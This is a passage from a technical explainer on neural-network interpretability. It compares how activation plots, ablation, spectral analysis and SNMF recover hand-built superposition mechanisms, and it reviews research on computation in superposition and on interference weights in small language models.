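The two names of a famous person match on all three bits, so three neurons output 1 and the score is 0.5. Each bit that differs lowers the score by 1. Peyton Ruth combines 101 with 111, which differ in one bit, so it scores −0.5. Of the 56 false pairs, 24 score −0.5, 24 score −1.5, and 8 score −2.5.

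Doubling the number of people adds one bit and two neurons, so 64 names need only 12 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses similar neurons, each of which checks whether at least two inputs in its group are on. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with 50 neurons learned a related scheme through training. It computes 100 functions by giving each input feature a sparse binary codeword over the neurons.

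The subtractive network needs only two neurons. It numbers the people from 1 to 8 and gives each first name its number and each last name minus its number. Adding the two gives a mismatch s, which is zero for famous people and nonzero for everyone else. The neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), and both count against the name. One suitable score is 0.5 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). With Babe Ruth as number 1 and Peyton Manning as number 2, four of the pairs give:

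| Pair | s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(−s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Manning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Babe Manning | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The post's table mistakenly puts the activation for Peyton Ruth in the ReLU(−s) column, even though s is positive. This doesn't change the verdict.

Two neurons are enough for any number of people, as long as no two of them share a first or last name. Suppose the network also had to accept Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson. Johnson would need the same number as Jordan, and Magic the same number as Michael, so the network would accept "Magic Jordan" too.

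### Plots: a clear table and an empty one

The activations of the additive network on the eight famous names fit in a small table:

| Neuron | 111 (Babe Ruth) | 110 | 101 (Peyton Manning) | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 (Michael Jordan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
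| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From this, someone who had never seen the design could learn that every neuron responds to four names and every name activates three neurons. They could infer the binary code because rows 4 to 6 are rows 1 to 3 with ones and zeros exchanged. No two columns are the same, so a later layer could also identify the person. For example, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2), where h₁ to h₃ are the first three activations, equals 1 for Babe Ruth and 0 for the other 63 pairs.

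The additive network itself doesn't use this information about identity, because its output only adds up the neurons, and all eight people score 0.5.

The usual way to interpret a neuron would fail here because the codes are arbitrary. A researcher who looked for what neuron 1's four athletes have in common might well find something, as the annotators of random directions in BERT did, but all 40,320 ways to assign the eight codes to the eight people lead to the same verdicts. The mixed rows are also weak evidence of superposition by themselves, for the reasons in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. It matters more that a decoder can recover each of the eight names from six neurons.

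Plotting only famous names also makes each neuron look more selective than it is. Neuron 1 is active on 16 of the 64 pairs, and 12 of those are false. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why no choice of weights could avoid this completely, in a study of how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. A neuron that adds up a term for each name receives the same total input from Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as from Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the first two both exceed its threshold, at least one of the others must as well. The additive network gets around the problem by requiring three neurons to agree.

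For the subtractive network, the same table has two rows of zeros, so both neurons look dead, although they do all the computation. On each false pair, exactly one of them is active. Each neuron's largest activation, 7, occurs when the highest-numbered person's first name is paired with the lowest-numbered person's last name, or the reverse. A list of top examples would suggest that the neuron detects that combination, but it ranks first only because of how the people are numbered. A plot of the incoming weights is much more informative, because it shows that each famous person's first and last names have equal and opposite weights.

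### Ablation: missed names and false acceptances

Setting neurons to zero and running all 64 pairs gives these errors:

| Neurons removed | Famous names lost | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: any one | 4 | 0 |
| Additive: a neuron and its complement | 8 | 0 |
| Additive: any other two | 6 | 0 |
| Subtractive: either one | 0 | 28 |
| Subtractive: both | 0 | 56 |

Removing neuron 1 lowers the output for the four names whose codes start with 1 from 0.5 to −0.5. Removing neuron 4 as well does the same to the other four, so the network rejects everything. Neurons 1 and 2 both respond to two of the same names, so removing this pair makes the network reject only six of the eight. For the additive network, the table of damage from single removals has the same pattern as the activation table.

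Overall accuracy would not show most of this. Losing one neuron lowers it from 100 to 94 per cent, and losing a complementary pair lowers it to 87.5 per cent, the same score as always answering "not famous".

In the subtractive network, ablating either neuron causes errors only on false pairs, so an experimenter who tested only the famous names would conclude that neither neuron does anything. Without ReLU(s), the network accepts every pair in which the first name has the larger number, which is half of the 56. Ablation can therefore detect both mechanisms, but only if the test includes inputs that the network should reject.

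The replacement value matters much more in the subtractive network than in the additive one. In the additive network, fixing a neuron at any constant up to 0.5 still loses four names, and a larger constant (up to 1) accepts 16 false pairs. No constant gives fewer than four errors, so the damage from setting the neuron to zero is a real loss of information. In the subtractive network, the average of ReLU(s) over all pairs is about 1.31. Fixing the neuron at this value pushes every score below zero, so the network accepts no false pairs and loses all eight famous names. An experimenter would conclude from the zero replacement that the neuron rejects false names, but might conclude from the mean replacement that it recognises famous ones.

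Removing a direction works worse than removing a neuron. Babe Ruth activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 equally, so his direction is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√3. If we project it out, every other person's score drops by 1 for each bit they share with him. Only Michael Jordan, who shares none, keeps a positive score, so trying to erase one name would erase seven. Setting the three weights from the input "Babe" to zero erases only Babe Ruth, which fits the earlier finding that pieces of the weights can be easier to separate than directions in the activations.

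### Spectrum: four dimensions for eight names

The singular values of the additive activation table are 3.46, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its rank is four, although it covers six neurons and eight names. Each complementary pair of neurons adds up to 1 on every famous name, so the last three neurons can be computed from the first three. The table's four dimensions therefore correspond to three bits and one constant. For 64 people, the same design would use 12 neurons and have rank 7, which is even further below the number of people.

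The largest singular value belongs to the direction in which all six neurons rise together, which is the only direction that affects the output. Activation along this direction is the same for every famous name, because each one activates three neurons. Standard PCA subtracts the average first, so it would discard this direction and return three equal components.

Because the three components are equal in size, the choice of components is arbitrary. The natural choice is one per bit, such as neuron 1 minus neuron 4, but a computer will probably return mixtures of these that don't show the individual bits.

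With the false pairs included, the singular values over all 64 pairs are 5.66, 4, 4, 4, 2.83 and 2.83, so the activations now fill all six dimensions. A complementary pair no longer always adds up to 1, because both neurons are 0 when the names disagree on that bit. If we subtract the averages, three components have variance 0.25 and three have variance 0.125. The output direction is among the weaker three, so even in this network, ranking components by variance would put the important one in the bottom half.

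In the subtractive network, the second neuron's incoming weights are minus the first's, so the weight matrix has rank one and a single nonzero singular value, 28.6. This correctly shows that the network reduces 16 inputs to one number before its ReLUs. The activations on the famous names don't show this, because all their singular values are zero. Over all 64 pairs, the activations have two equal singular values of 18.3, one per neuron, so again any pair of perpendicular directions would fit equally well.

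### SNMF: one table, several exact answers

SNMF can rebuild the additive table exactly with only four directions. The six activations always add up to 3, which meets Gillis and Kumar's condition for an exact answer with as many directions as the rank. One solution uses these directions:

| Direction over neurons 1 to 6 | Coefficient is 1 when |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | The first bit is 1 |
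| (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | The first bit is 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0) | The second bit is 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1) | The third bit is 1 |

Peyton Manning, with code 101, uses the first and last directions. Their sum is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which is correct. This solution finds the bits but arbitrarily treats the first one differently from the others. Eleven other solutions are equally sparse, with a different bit singled out or with ones and zeros exchanged, and infinitely many are less sparse.

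With more directions, the neurons and the people themselves also give exact solutions:

| k | Directions | Squared error | Average nonzero coefficients per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The bits, as above | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | The six neurons | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | The eight people's activation patterns | 0 | 1 |

The error can't be used to choose between them. As k rises from 1 to 4, the lowest possible error falls from 50 per cent of the total to 33, 17 and then 0, so a plot of error against k would suggest four features. At k = 2 and k = 3, more than one approximation achieves the lowest error because of the tied singular values, so two perfectly trained runs could return different features.

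The answer depends on which matrix has to be sparse. Allowing one nonzero entry in each column of Z, the nearest equivalent of Shafran and colleagues' pruning rule in a layer this small, leaves the six neurons as the only exact answer at k = 6. This constraint can never find the people, because each person uses three neurons. Allowing one nonzero coefficient per input selects the people at k = 8. Most of us would call that answer right, but with eight inputs it is also the lookup table that the method could produce from meaningless data.

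Preferring sparse coefficients wouldn't lead us to the neurons at k = 6 either. We could keep the four directions from the first solution, add the complete patterns of the two people whose second and third bits are both 1, and need only 1.5 coefficients per name. Roe and Goldstein make the general point in *alternative models of superposition* that methods that decompose activations or weights may have no safe way to decide how many features to look for.

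Including the false pairs removes most of this freedom. The table for all 64 pairs has rank six, so four directions can no longer reproduce it exactly. Nor can the eight people's patterns, which span only four dimensions. Some false pairs agree on a single bit and activate only one neuron. At k = 6, the six neurons are then the sparsest exact solution, which is unique apart from rescaling and reordering. SNMF thus recovers the mechanism, in which each neuron checks one bit, but no longer returns the people as features. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the experimenter wanted the parts of the computation or the things the network recognises.

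When the inputs are only famous names, the subtractive network gives SNMF a matrix of zeros, so there are no features to find. When the false pairs are included, two directions are enough to reconstruct the matrix, and the sparsest choice is again the two neurons. Their coefficients equal the size of the mismatch. SNMF correctly finds no feature for Babe Ruth or any other person, because the hidden layer gives the same output for every famous person.

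### What training produced

The post also describes a six-neuron network trained on the task. The researchers expected it to have room for the additive design and little else, but it learned a mixture. A couple of neurons raised the score for famous pairs in the additive way, and others worked two at a time to lower the score for false pairs. The researchers had not thought of this subtractive mechanism beforehand, and they built the two-neuron network to show it in its purest form.

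The post also describes a separate experiment on networks with only two neurons, using LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Training reliably found the subtractive solution if the scores started out negative, though the post gives no success rates. From other starting points, training tended to get stuck and needed help, such as an aggressive schedule for lowering the learning rate or the noise from training on small batches.

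The researchers then added random noise to every learned parameter, in proportion to the parameter's size. Noise of about 10 per cent was enough to lower accuracy, but further training restored the perfect solution. Recovery became harder as the noise increased. The handmade version suggests why the solution is sensitive to noise. For person number 8, the weights of 8 and −8 must cancel. Noise of 10 per cent on each gives their sum a standard deviation of about 1.1, but the score tolerates only a mismatch of less than 0.5.

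A mixed network would be harder to analyse than either pure design. Suppose four of its six neurons formed two subtractive pairs, each of which could reject every false name without the other. Removing any one of the four would cause no errors, so only the two additive neurons would appear to matter in single ablations. The same would be true in a table of activations on famous names, where the four subtractive neurons would all be zero. To find them, an experimenter would have to plot activations on false names or remove neurons from both subtractive pairs at once.

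The researchers suspect that larger networks also use the additive design, because later layers may need the person's identity. For example, a language model that recognises Michael Jordan must still retrieve his sport, and the subtractive network discards the information needed to do that. The researchers left the search for such neurons to future work.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Right | Missed | Left undecided |
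|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | The binary code in the additive activations, and the cancelling weights in the subtractive network | Both subtractive neurons, when the plot shows activations on famous names only | Whether anything uses the information about who the person is |
| Ablation | Additive neurons are needed to accept famous names, subtractive ones to reject false pairs | The subtractive neurons, when the test covers famous names only, and possibly any neurons with a backup | What a subtractive neuron does, since zero and the mean give opposite kinds of error |
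| Spectrum | Four dimensions for the famous names in the additive network, and the single number s in the subtractive weights | The number of people, and which direction matters to the output | Which three directions are the bits |
| SNMF | The neurons of both networks, with all 64 pairs, the right k and sparse coefficients | Everything in the subtractive network, when the data contain famous names only | Whether the additive network has four, six or eight features, when the data contain famous names only |

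## How can one tell whether a small network computes in superposition?

The designers of the name-recognition networks knew how those networks worked because they had written the weights. To establish that a trained network computes in superposition, one has to show that a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and that it does better than a layer that gives each neuron one function and ignores the remaining functions. In 2025, a network with 50 neurons seemed to pass this test by computing 100 functions, but its advantage over the simpler layer turned out to have another cause. A version trained with a different loss probably does compute in superposition.

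### The baseline for 100 functions and 50 neurons

The task has 100 inputs. Each input x_i is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. The network must output ReLU(x_i) for every input. It has 50 ReLU neurons, and its outputs are weighted sums of their activations.

One neuron can compute ReLU(x_i) exactly, so a network with 50 neurons can compute 50 of the 100 functions and output 0 for the rest. The target of an ignored function is positive with probability p/2. When it is positive, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its square averages 1/3. The mean squared error is therefore p/6 for each ignored function and p/12, or about 0.083p, over all 100. If the loss uses the fourth power of the error, the average over all 100 is p/20.

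With squared error, a network can barely improve on this baseline, so we can't rely on a much lower error as a sign that it is sharing its neurons successfully. If the targets are independent and each output is a weighted sum of m neurons plus a constant, the R² values of all the targets add up to at most m. This is because the squared correlations between one number and a set of independent targets can't add up to more than 1, and m neurons provide at most m uncorrelated numbers. With 50 neurons and 100 targets, the average R² can't exceed 1/2. The baseline already reaches 1/2 if it outputs the average value of each function it ignores, a change that lowers its error by less than 1 per cent at p = 0.02. The same limit stopped a linear decoder from recovering two features from one dimension.

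The limit no longer holds if the targets are correlated or if the outputs pass through another ReLU.

### Early examples and lower bounds

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute 100 absolute values. These networks had a ReLU at the output. An absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so without sharing neurons between functions, the networks could have computed only 20 of them.

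Theorists have mostly studied pairs of on/off inputs. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed a layer from which a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of d inputs. As described earlier, each neuron fires when at least two inputs in its group are on. The groups are chosen at random. To check whether inputs 3 and 7 are both on, one averages the outputs of the neurons that read both. Other inputs sometimes make these neurons fire, but this is rare if few inputs are on.

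Shi and colleagues report that, for a fixed error, the number of neurons in this design grows only as (log d)^8. Ignoring constant factors, a million inputs would need about 25 billion neurons for 500 billion pairs, which is fewer than one per pair. But a thousand inputs would need about 97 million neurons, far more than the 499,500 pairs. The proof doesn't establish that a small layer can use fewer neurons than pairs this way, or that training would find the design.

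In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the same problem with a limited number of neurons. The networks learned dense circuits, which differed from the sparse design in some key ways, as Newgas explains in the post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*.

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds on the size of networks that compute in superposition, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of problems, including permutations and pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. A counting argument explains the form of these bounds. There are m′! ways to permute m′ features, and each needs different weights. Distinguishing them takes about m′ log m′ bits, so the number of parameters must grow at that rate if each holds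 a fixed number of bits. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² parameters, so the bound on neurons is the square root of the bound on parameters.

For a million features, again ignoring constants, the bounds are about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters. The number of neurons needed just to store sparse features grows only as log m′, which is about 20 for a million features. The AND design can use fewer neurons than the square-root bound because it solves one fixed problem, whereas the bound applies to networks that must be able to solve any problem in a large family.

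### A network that seemed to pass

Braun and colleagues trained the disputed network as a test case for parameter decomposition. A fixed random matrix maps each of the 100 inputs to its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The 50 neurons read from and write to this space. A residual connection adds the original vector to their output, and the network reads its outputs along the same 100 directions. The targets were x_i + ReLU(x_i), so the residual connection was meant to supply x_i, leaving the neurons to compute only the ReLUs. The squared error was about 0.06p per function, well below 0.083p, and the network treated all 100 functions alike.

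However, the residual connection doesn't supply exactly x_i. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have dot products of about 0.03 in size, so each reading picks up a little of the other inputs. The neurons have to correct these errors as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the targets

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

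where the matrix M contains the corrections. They then changed M and left the rest of the task alone:

| Mixing matrix M | Result |
|---|---|
| Random, with no embedding behind it | The same kind of solution, still better than the baseline |
| Scaled up from zero | The advantage grows, peaks when the entries are about 0.03 in size, then shrinks |
| Zero | No advantage |
| Nonzero at first, then zero during further training | The loss jumps to the baseline or above it |

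The last result is evidence against Braun and colleagues' suggestion that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. If that were all it did, a network that had already learned the solution should have kept its advantage on the clean targets.

Mixing helps because it correlates the targets. If M is symmetric and the targets are combined along one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue λ, the variance of the combination is 1 + 2λ + 2λ² times what it would be without mixing. A symmetric matrix of this size with random entries of about 0.03 has eigenvalues of roughly 0.3. If half the eigenvalues are 0.3 and half are −0.3, the factor is 1.78 for 50 combinations and 0.58 for the other 50. The neurons can represent the 50 that vary most, so the lowest possible error falls to 0.58 of the baseline. The trained network reached about 0.72, and Bhagat and colleagues found that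 its neurons' directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors.

Shi and colleagues note that these experiments were single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism remains unknown. But the case against computation in superposition doesn't depend on knowing the full mechanism, because the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed, as expected from the limit on squared error.

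### Changing the loss

Removing the residual connection makes the test fair but doesn't make the network share neurons between functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, confirmed that a network trained on the clean targets with squared error computes only half the functions. They then trained the same network to minimise the fourth power of the error.

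An example with two functions and one neuron shows why this makes a difference. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and each output receives half of its activation. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both outputs are 0.5 instead of 1 and 0, so the squared errors add up to 0.5. If the neuron computed only the first function, the squared error would be 0 when x₁ was on and 1 when x₂ was on, which also averages 0.5. With fourth powers, sharing the neuron gives an error of 0.125, while ignoring one function still gives an average of 0.5. For an exponent r, the error from sharing is 2^(2 − r) times the error from ignoring one function, so sharing is better whenever r is above 2.

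The experiments fit this calculation. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave a network with similar errors on all 100 functions. The coefficient of variation of the errors, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, was between 0.028 and 0.046 for these exponents and 0.999 for squared error. A network that computes exactly half the functions perfectly and does not compute the rest at all would have a coefficient of 1.

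Even errors are not enough, because the network with mixed targets also treated its functions alike. The comparison with baselines on clean targets is stronger evidence:

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| 50 functions exact, an imitated constant for the rest | 26 |
| 50 functions exact, 0 for the rest | 28 |
| Random weights | 56 |

The network has no biases, so it can only approximate the constant with the activations of other neurons. At p = 0.02, the sparsity used in training, a true constant would lower the second network's loss by about 37 per cent. The loss would still be about 18 times that of the trained network, so the missing biases don't explain the result.

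### Codewords and how the network reads them

The incoming weights of the trained network form two separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each input has large weights to only five to seven of the 50 neurons, and these neurons are its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

When x_i = 1, the neurons in its codeword receive about 0.34 and fire, while the others receive about −0.02 and stay off. When x_i = −1, the signs reverse, so the codeword neurons stay off and the others receive only about 0.02. The layer responds strongly to positive values of each input and hardly at all to negative ones, as a ReLU should, although no input has its own neuron.

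Two codewords share about 0.55 neurons on average, so an active input also sends a weak false signal to the outputs of other functions. The outgoing weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the incoming weights (cosine similarity 0.996). A pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing another matrix. Here it can't undo the incoming weights completely, because the layer compresses 100 numbers into 50. Since the codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse computes each function's output mainly from the neurons in that function's codeword.

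The correct output reaches only about 81 per cent of its proper value. Scaling down all the outputs also reduces the false readings, which are far more common because most functions should output 0 on any given input.

To test whether the codeword identifies the function, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair whose codewords had the same length, the largest output shifted to the second input's function. This supports the idea that the codeword identifies the function, but it isn't evidence that functions share neurons, because a network with one neuron per function would pass the same test on the 50 functions it computes.

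### Replacing the trained code with a designed one

If this account is right, most of the weights' exact values should not matter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote the codewords as a table C, with a row for each neuron, a column for each input, and a 1 wherever the neuron belongs to the input's codeword. They then replaced all 10,000 weights with

W_in = aC + b(1 − C)

W_out = c W_in⁺

where W_in⁺ is the pseudoinverse. Only three numbers remain to be fitted: a for the large weights, b for the small ones and c for the scale of the output. With the trained network's own codewords, the loss was 1.13 times that of the original.

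The most convincing test was to discard the trained codewords as well. The researchers generated new ones, each with five neurons, and fitted the three numbers again. Some codes were random, and others were regular, meaning that every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. In some versions they also reduced the overlaps by repeatedly picking two codewords, exchanging a neuron between them, and keeping the exchange unless it increased the sum of the squared overlaps:

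| Codewords | Loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Regular | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Regular, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Taken from the trained network | 1.13 |

A code designed without looking at the trained weights therefore works as well as the learned one, once both are reduced to three numbers. Ablation can show that a network needs some part, but this substitution shows that a simple description can reproduce nearly all of the performance. It also shows that short codewords with small, even overlaps work well, and that the particular choice of neurons hardly matters.

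The remaining 12 or 13 per cent comes from details that the description leaves out. Fitting every incoming weight separately lowers the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times the original. Keeping the three-number encoder but training the outgoing weights freely lowers it to 1.06 times. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67 per cent of the variation among the large weights, and the rest is unexplained.

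They also restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, this time without the residual connection, and got the same kind of code. This is further evidence that the residual connection, and not the embedding alone, had confounded the earlier test. A larger network with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons again had even errors, but they didn't check whether it used codewords. They next plan to test parameter decomposition on the 50-neuron network, where the answer is known. The original was meant for the same purpose.

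### Similar codes on other tasks

At about the same time, *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) found sparse binary codes in a network with a different task. The input is a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and the network must give equal probability to those tokens and none to the others. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records which items are in a set by switching on a few bits in an array for each item.

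Suppose tokens A, B and C have the codes {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. If the input contains A and B, positions 1 to 4 are on. The hidden layer evens out the values at these positions, so each is either on or off. A token gets the highest score if all its positions are on. A and B get this score, but so does C, which is a false positive. Such errors are rare if the codes are sparse enough, and this method never misses a token that is present.

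The trained network made the errors that this mechanism predicts. In the false positive that Gibson examined, the positions used by the input tokens covered the extra token's whole code, and tokens with one position uncovered got much smaller probabilities. The large incoming and outgoing weights also formed exactly the same pattern. Gibson's explanation does not fully account for how evenly the network divides the probability, so it is incomplete in much the same way as the account of the 50-neuron network. However, the 50-neuron network makes small errors on many outputs at once, while Gibson's is usually almost exactly right and occasionally adds a whole token.

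In both networks, the researchers could read the code directly from the weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) had already proposed this as a general method in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They looked only at whether each weight was positive, negative or zero, in small networks trained to compute logical formulas.

One theory is that inputs that must be combined share a code. To compute "x₃ and x₆", for instance, a network might give both inputs positive weights to neurons 4 and 10, each of which then computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). If two columns of the weight matrix have the same pattern, one can infer that the network combines those inputs, without running it. In the additive name-recognition network, the first and last names of each famous person share a code. The 50-neuron network gives every input its own code because each of its functions takes only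 one input.

Adler and colleagues found these patterns much more often than expected by chance, and saw them emerge gradually during training. As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit all the codes, and their accuracy broke down. Reading codes from signs works best when the weights are as clearly separated as they are here. It would be less useful on dense circuits like those Newgas found, where a neuron may contribute to many outputs.

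### Evidence that random networks also produce

Researchers made progress on this dispute by changing the targets, comparing the result with the right baseline, and replacing the trained weights with designed ones. Several other measurements can't settle the question because networks that have learned nothing give similar results.

One test is how close the weights come to the lowest possible interference, which is n(n − m)/m for n features in m dimensions and is reached by tight frames. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, applied the same minimum to linear readouts scaled so that each feature's own reading is 1. They trained networks with twice as many features as neurons. With 50 neurons and the fourth-power loss, the best linear readout of the incoming weights came within 0.06 per cent of the minimum. Random weights came within 2 per cent, so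 being close to the minimum is weak evidence of efficient learning. Even a useless code can reach the minimum, as the weights [1, 1] do for two features in one dimension.

Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many on/off features can be on together before a threshold on a weighted sum fails for at least one of them. The method works for any number of active features below the value shown:

| Incoming weights | 50 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 400 neurons |
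|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with fourth-power loss | 4.49 | 6.02 | 8.04 | 10.51 |
| Trained with squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Random | 3.16 | 4.43 | 6.24 | 8.91 |

These results confirm that the loss has a large effect, which is useful because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the three studies in the original dispute share a senior author. But random weights do almost as well as the fourth-power networks, trailing them by 30 per cent at 50 neurons and only 15 per cent at 400. The calculation also uses the weighted sums before the ReLUs, so it measures how well the layer keeps its inputs apart, not what it computes from them.

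A probe's success in reading "x₃ and x₆" from a trained layer also doesn't show that training produced that function or that later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that a linear probe can already read every pairwise AND from suitable random layers, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider.

Even the comparison with the baseline, a network that ignores half its functions, depends on how one measures error. For 100 functions and 50 neurons, the minimum interference is 100, spread over 9,900 false readings. Their typical size is therefore at least 0.10, or 0.08 if the correct readings are scaled down to 0.81. With that scaling, when one input is on at value 1, the squares of the 99 false readings add up to at least 0.66 on average, and the squared shortfall in the correct reading adds 0.04. The total is about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the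 baseline. By squared error, the fourth-power network is at least 38 per cent worse than the baseline on these inputs, although its fourth-power loss over all inputs is 28 times lower.

The right measure depends on how a later layer uses the outputs. If the layer adds up many of them, the small false readings can accumulate. If it applies a threshold, it can usually separate a reading of 0.8 from false readings of around 0.08, and can then use all 100 functions instead of 50. The claim that the network computes in superposition therefore relies on a nonlinear step after the readout.

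## Do findings from small networks hold in language models?

The toy results carry over only if language models meet the conditions that produced them. Their features have to be sparse, and the models have to write them as directions. There must be more features than dimensions, so that the directions overlap, and the network must tolerate the resulting interference or filter it out. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers can check these conditions only in part:

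| Condition | What one can check without such a list | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | How often a named property occurs, such as French text | How sparse the unnamed features are |
| Linear directions | Whether a linear probe reads a named property, and whether adding its direction changes the output | Whether every feature is a direction |
| More features than dimensions | Only cases where the features are obvious, such as the words a model can read | How many features the middle layers represent |
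| Tolerated or filtered interference | Whether removing one connection raises or lowers the loss | Interference between features that nobody has found |

The second condition is fairly well supported. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong one, that all of them are. Successful probes and steering support the weak hypothesis, while features that need several dimensions are evidence against the strong one. Shi and colleagues point out that a claim of superposition about particular features needs only the weak hypothesis.

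### A one-layer transformer with 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) moved from toy models to a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The model had one attention layer and one fully connected layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

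The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 units in detail. They argued that its typical unit was interpretable, and that several units had specific effects on the model's predictions even though no single neuron matched those units. Similar features also appeared in separately trained models. The researchers took this as a hint that features exist beyond any one model, but stayed agnostic about whether networks are really made of features.

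These results fit superposition, but the 4,096 units are not a count of features, because the experimenters chose that number.

The same team also tried to build language models without superposition, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two:

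loss when the neuron fires for A only: (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82

loss when it fires for A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The shared neuron gives the lower loss. But its activation does not distinguish A from B, so the two features are not in superposition.

The example depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise. With squared error, which the 2022 toy model uses, both arrangements have a loss of exactly 0.5. Training a language model can therefore favour polysemantic neurons for a reason that is absent from the standard toy model, and a researcher who relied on the toy model would probably mistake the resulting polysemanticity for superposition.

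### Interference weights in toy models

If features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. When one feature writes to a space and a later feature reads from it, the strength of their connection, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the direction written and the direction read. If the space has more features than dimensions, this product is rarely zero, even for unrelated features. The resulting unwanted connections are called interference weights.

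Olah and colleagues reproduced them in the 2022 toy model by treating the entries of W^T W as connections between features. The model's task is to copy each feature to itself, so the diagonal entries are the wanted connections and the others may be interference. They used 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature on 2 per cent of the time, and measured how the loss changed when they removed each entry.

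They then trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the connections from features to output tokens in two language models. This suggests that those models also had interference weights, though other differences between the models could produce the same pattern.

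In this toy model the useful weights are mostly the large ones, so discarding small weights would remove most of the interference. Separating the two looked harder in real models. For a feature that detects base64, a way of writing data as text, the useful weights and the interference overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues imitated this with a network that had to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix and v a constant, for 128 features in 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference overlapped in that network too.

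Comparing two training runs is also an unreliable test, because both networks may settle on the same arrangement of features, and then their interference will match too. The researchers had to search for settings where this didn't happen. They describe all these findings as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

### Interference weights in a trained language model

For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and its parts pass information through a 256-dimensional space. The researchers computed every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, output tokens and 4,096 features found by a transcoder. There were 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

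Some of these weights connect input tokens directly to output tokens. Evidence from these connections doesn't depend on a dictionary having found the right features, because the tokens are already known. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of connections that passes through 256 dimensions has a rank of at most 256, so the connections cannot all take their optimal values.

The researchers scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

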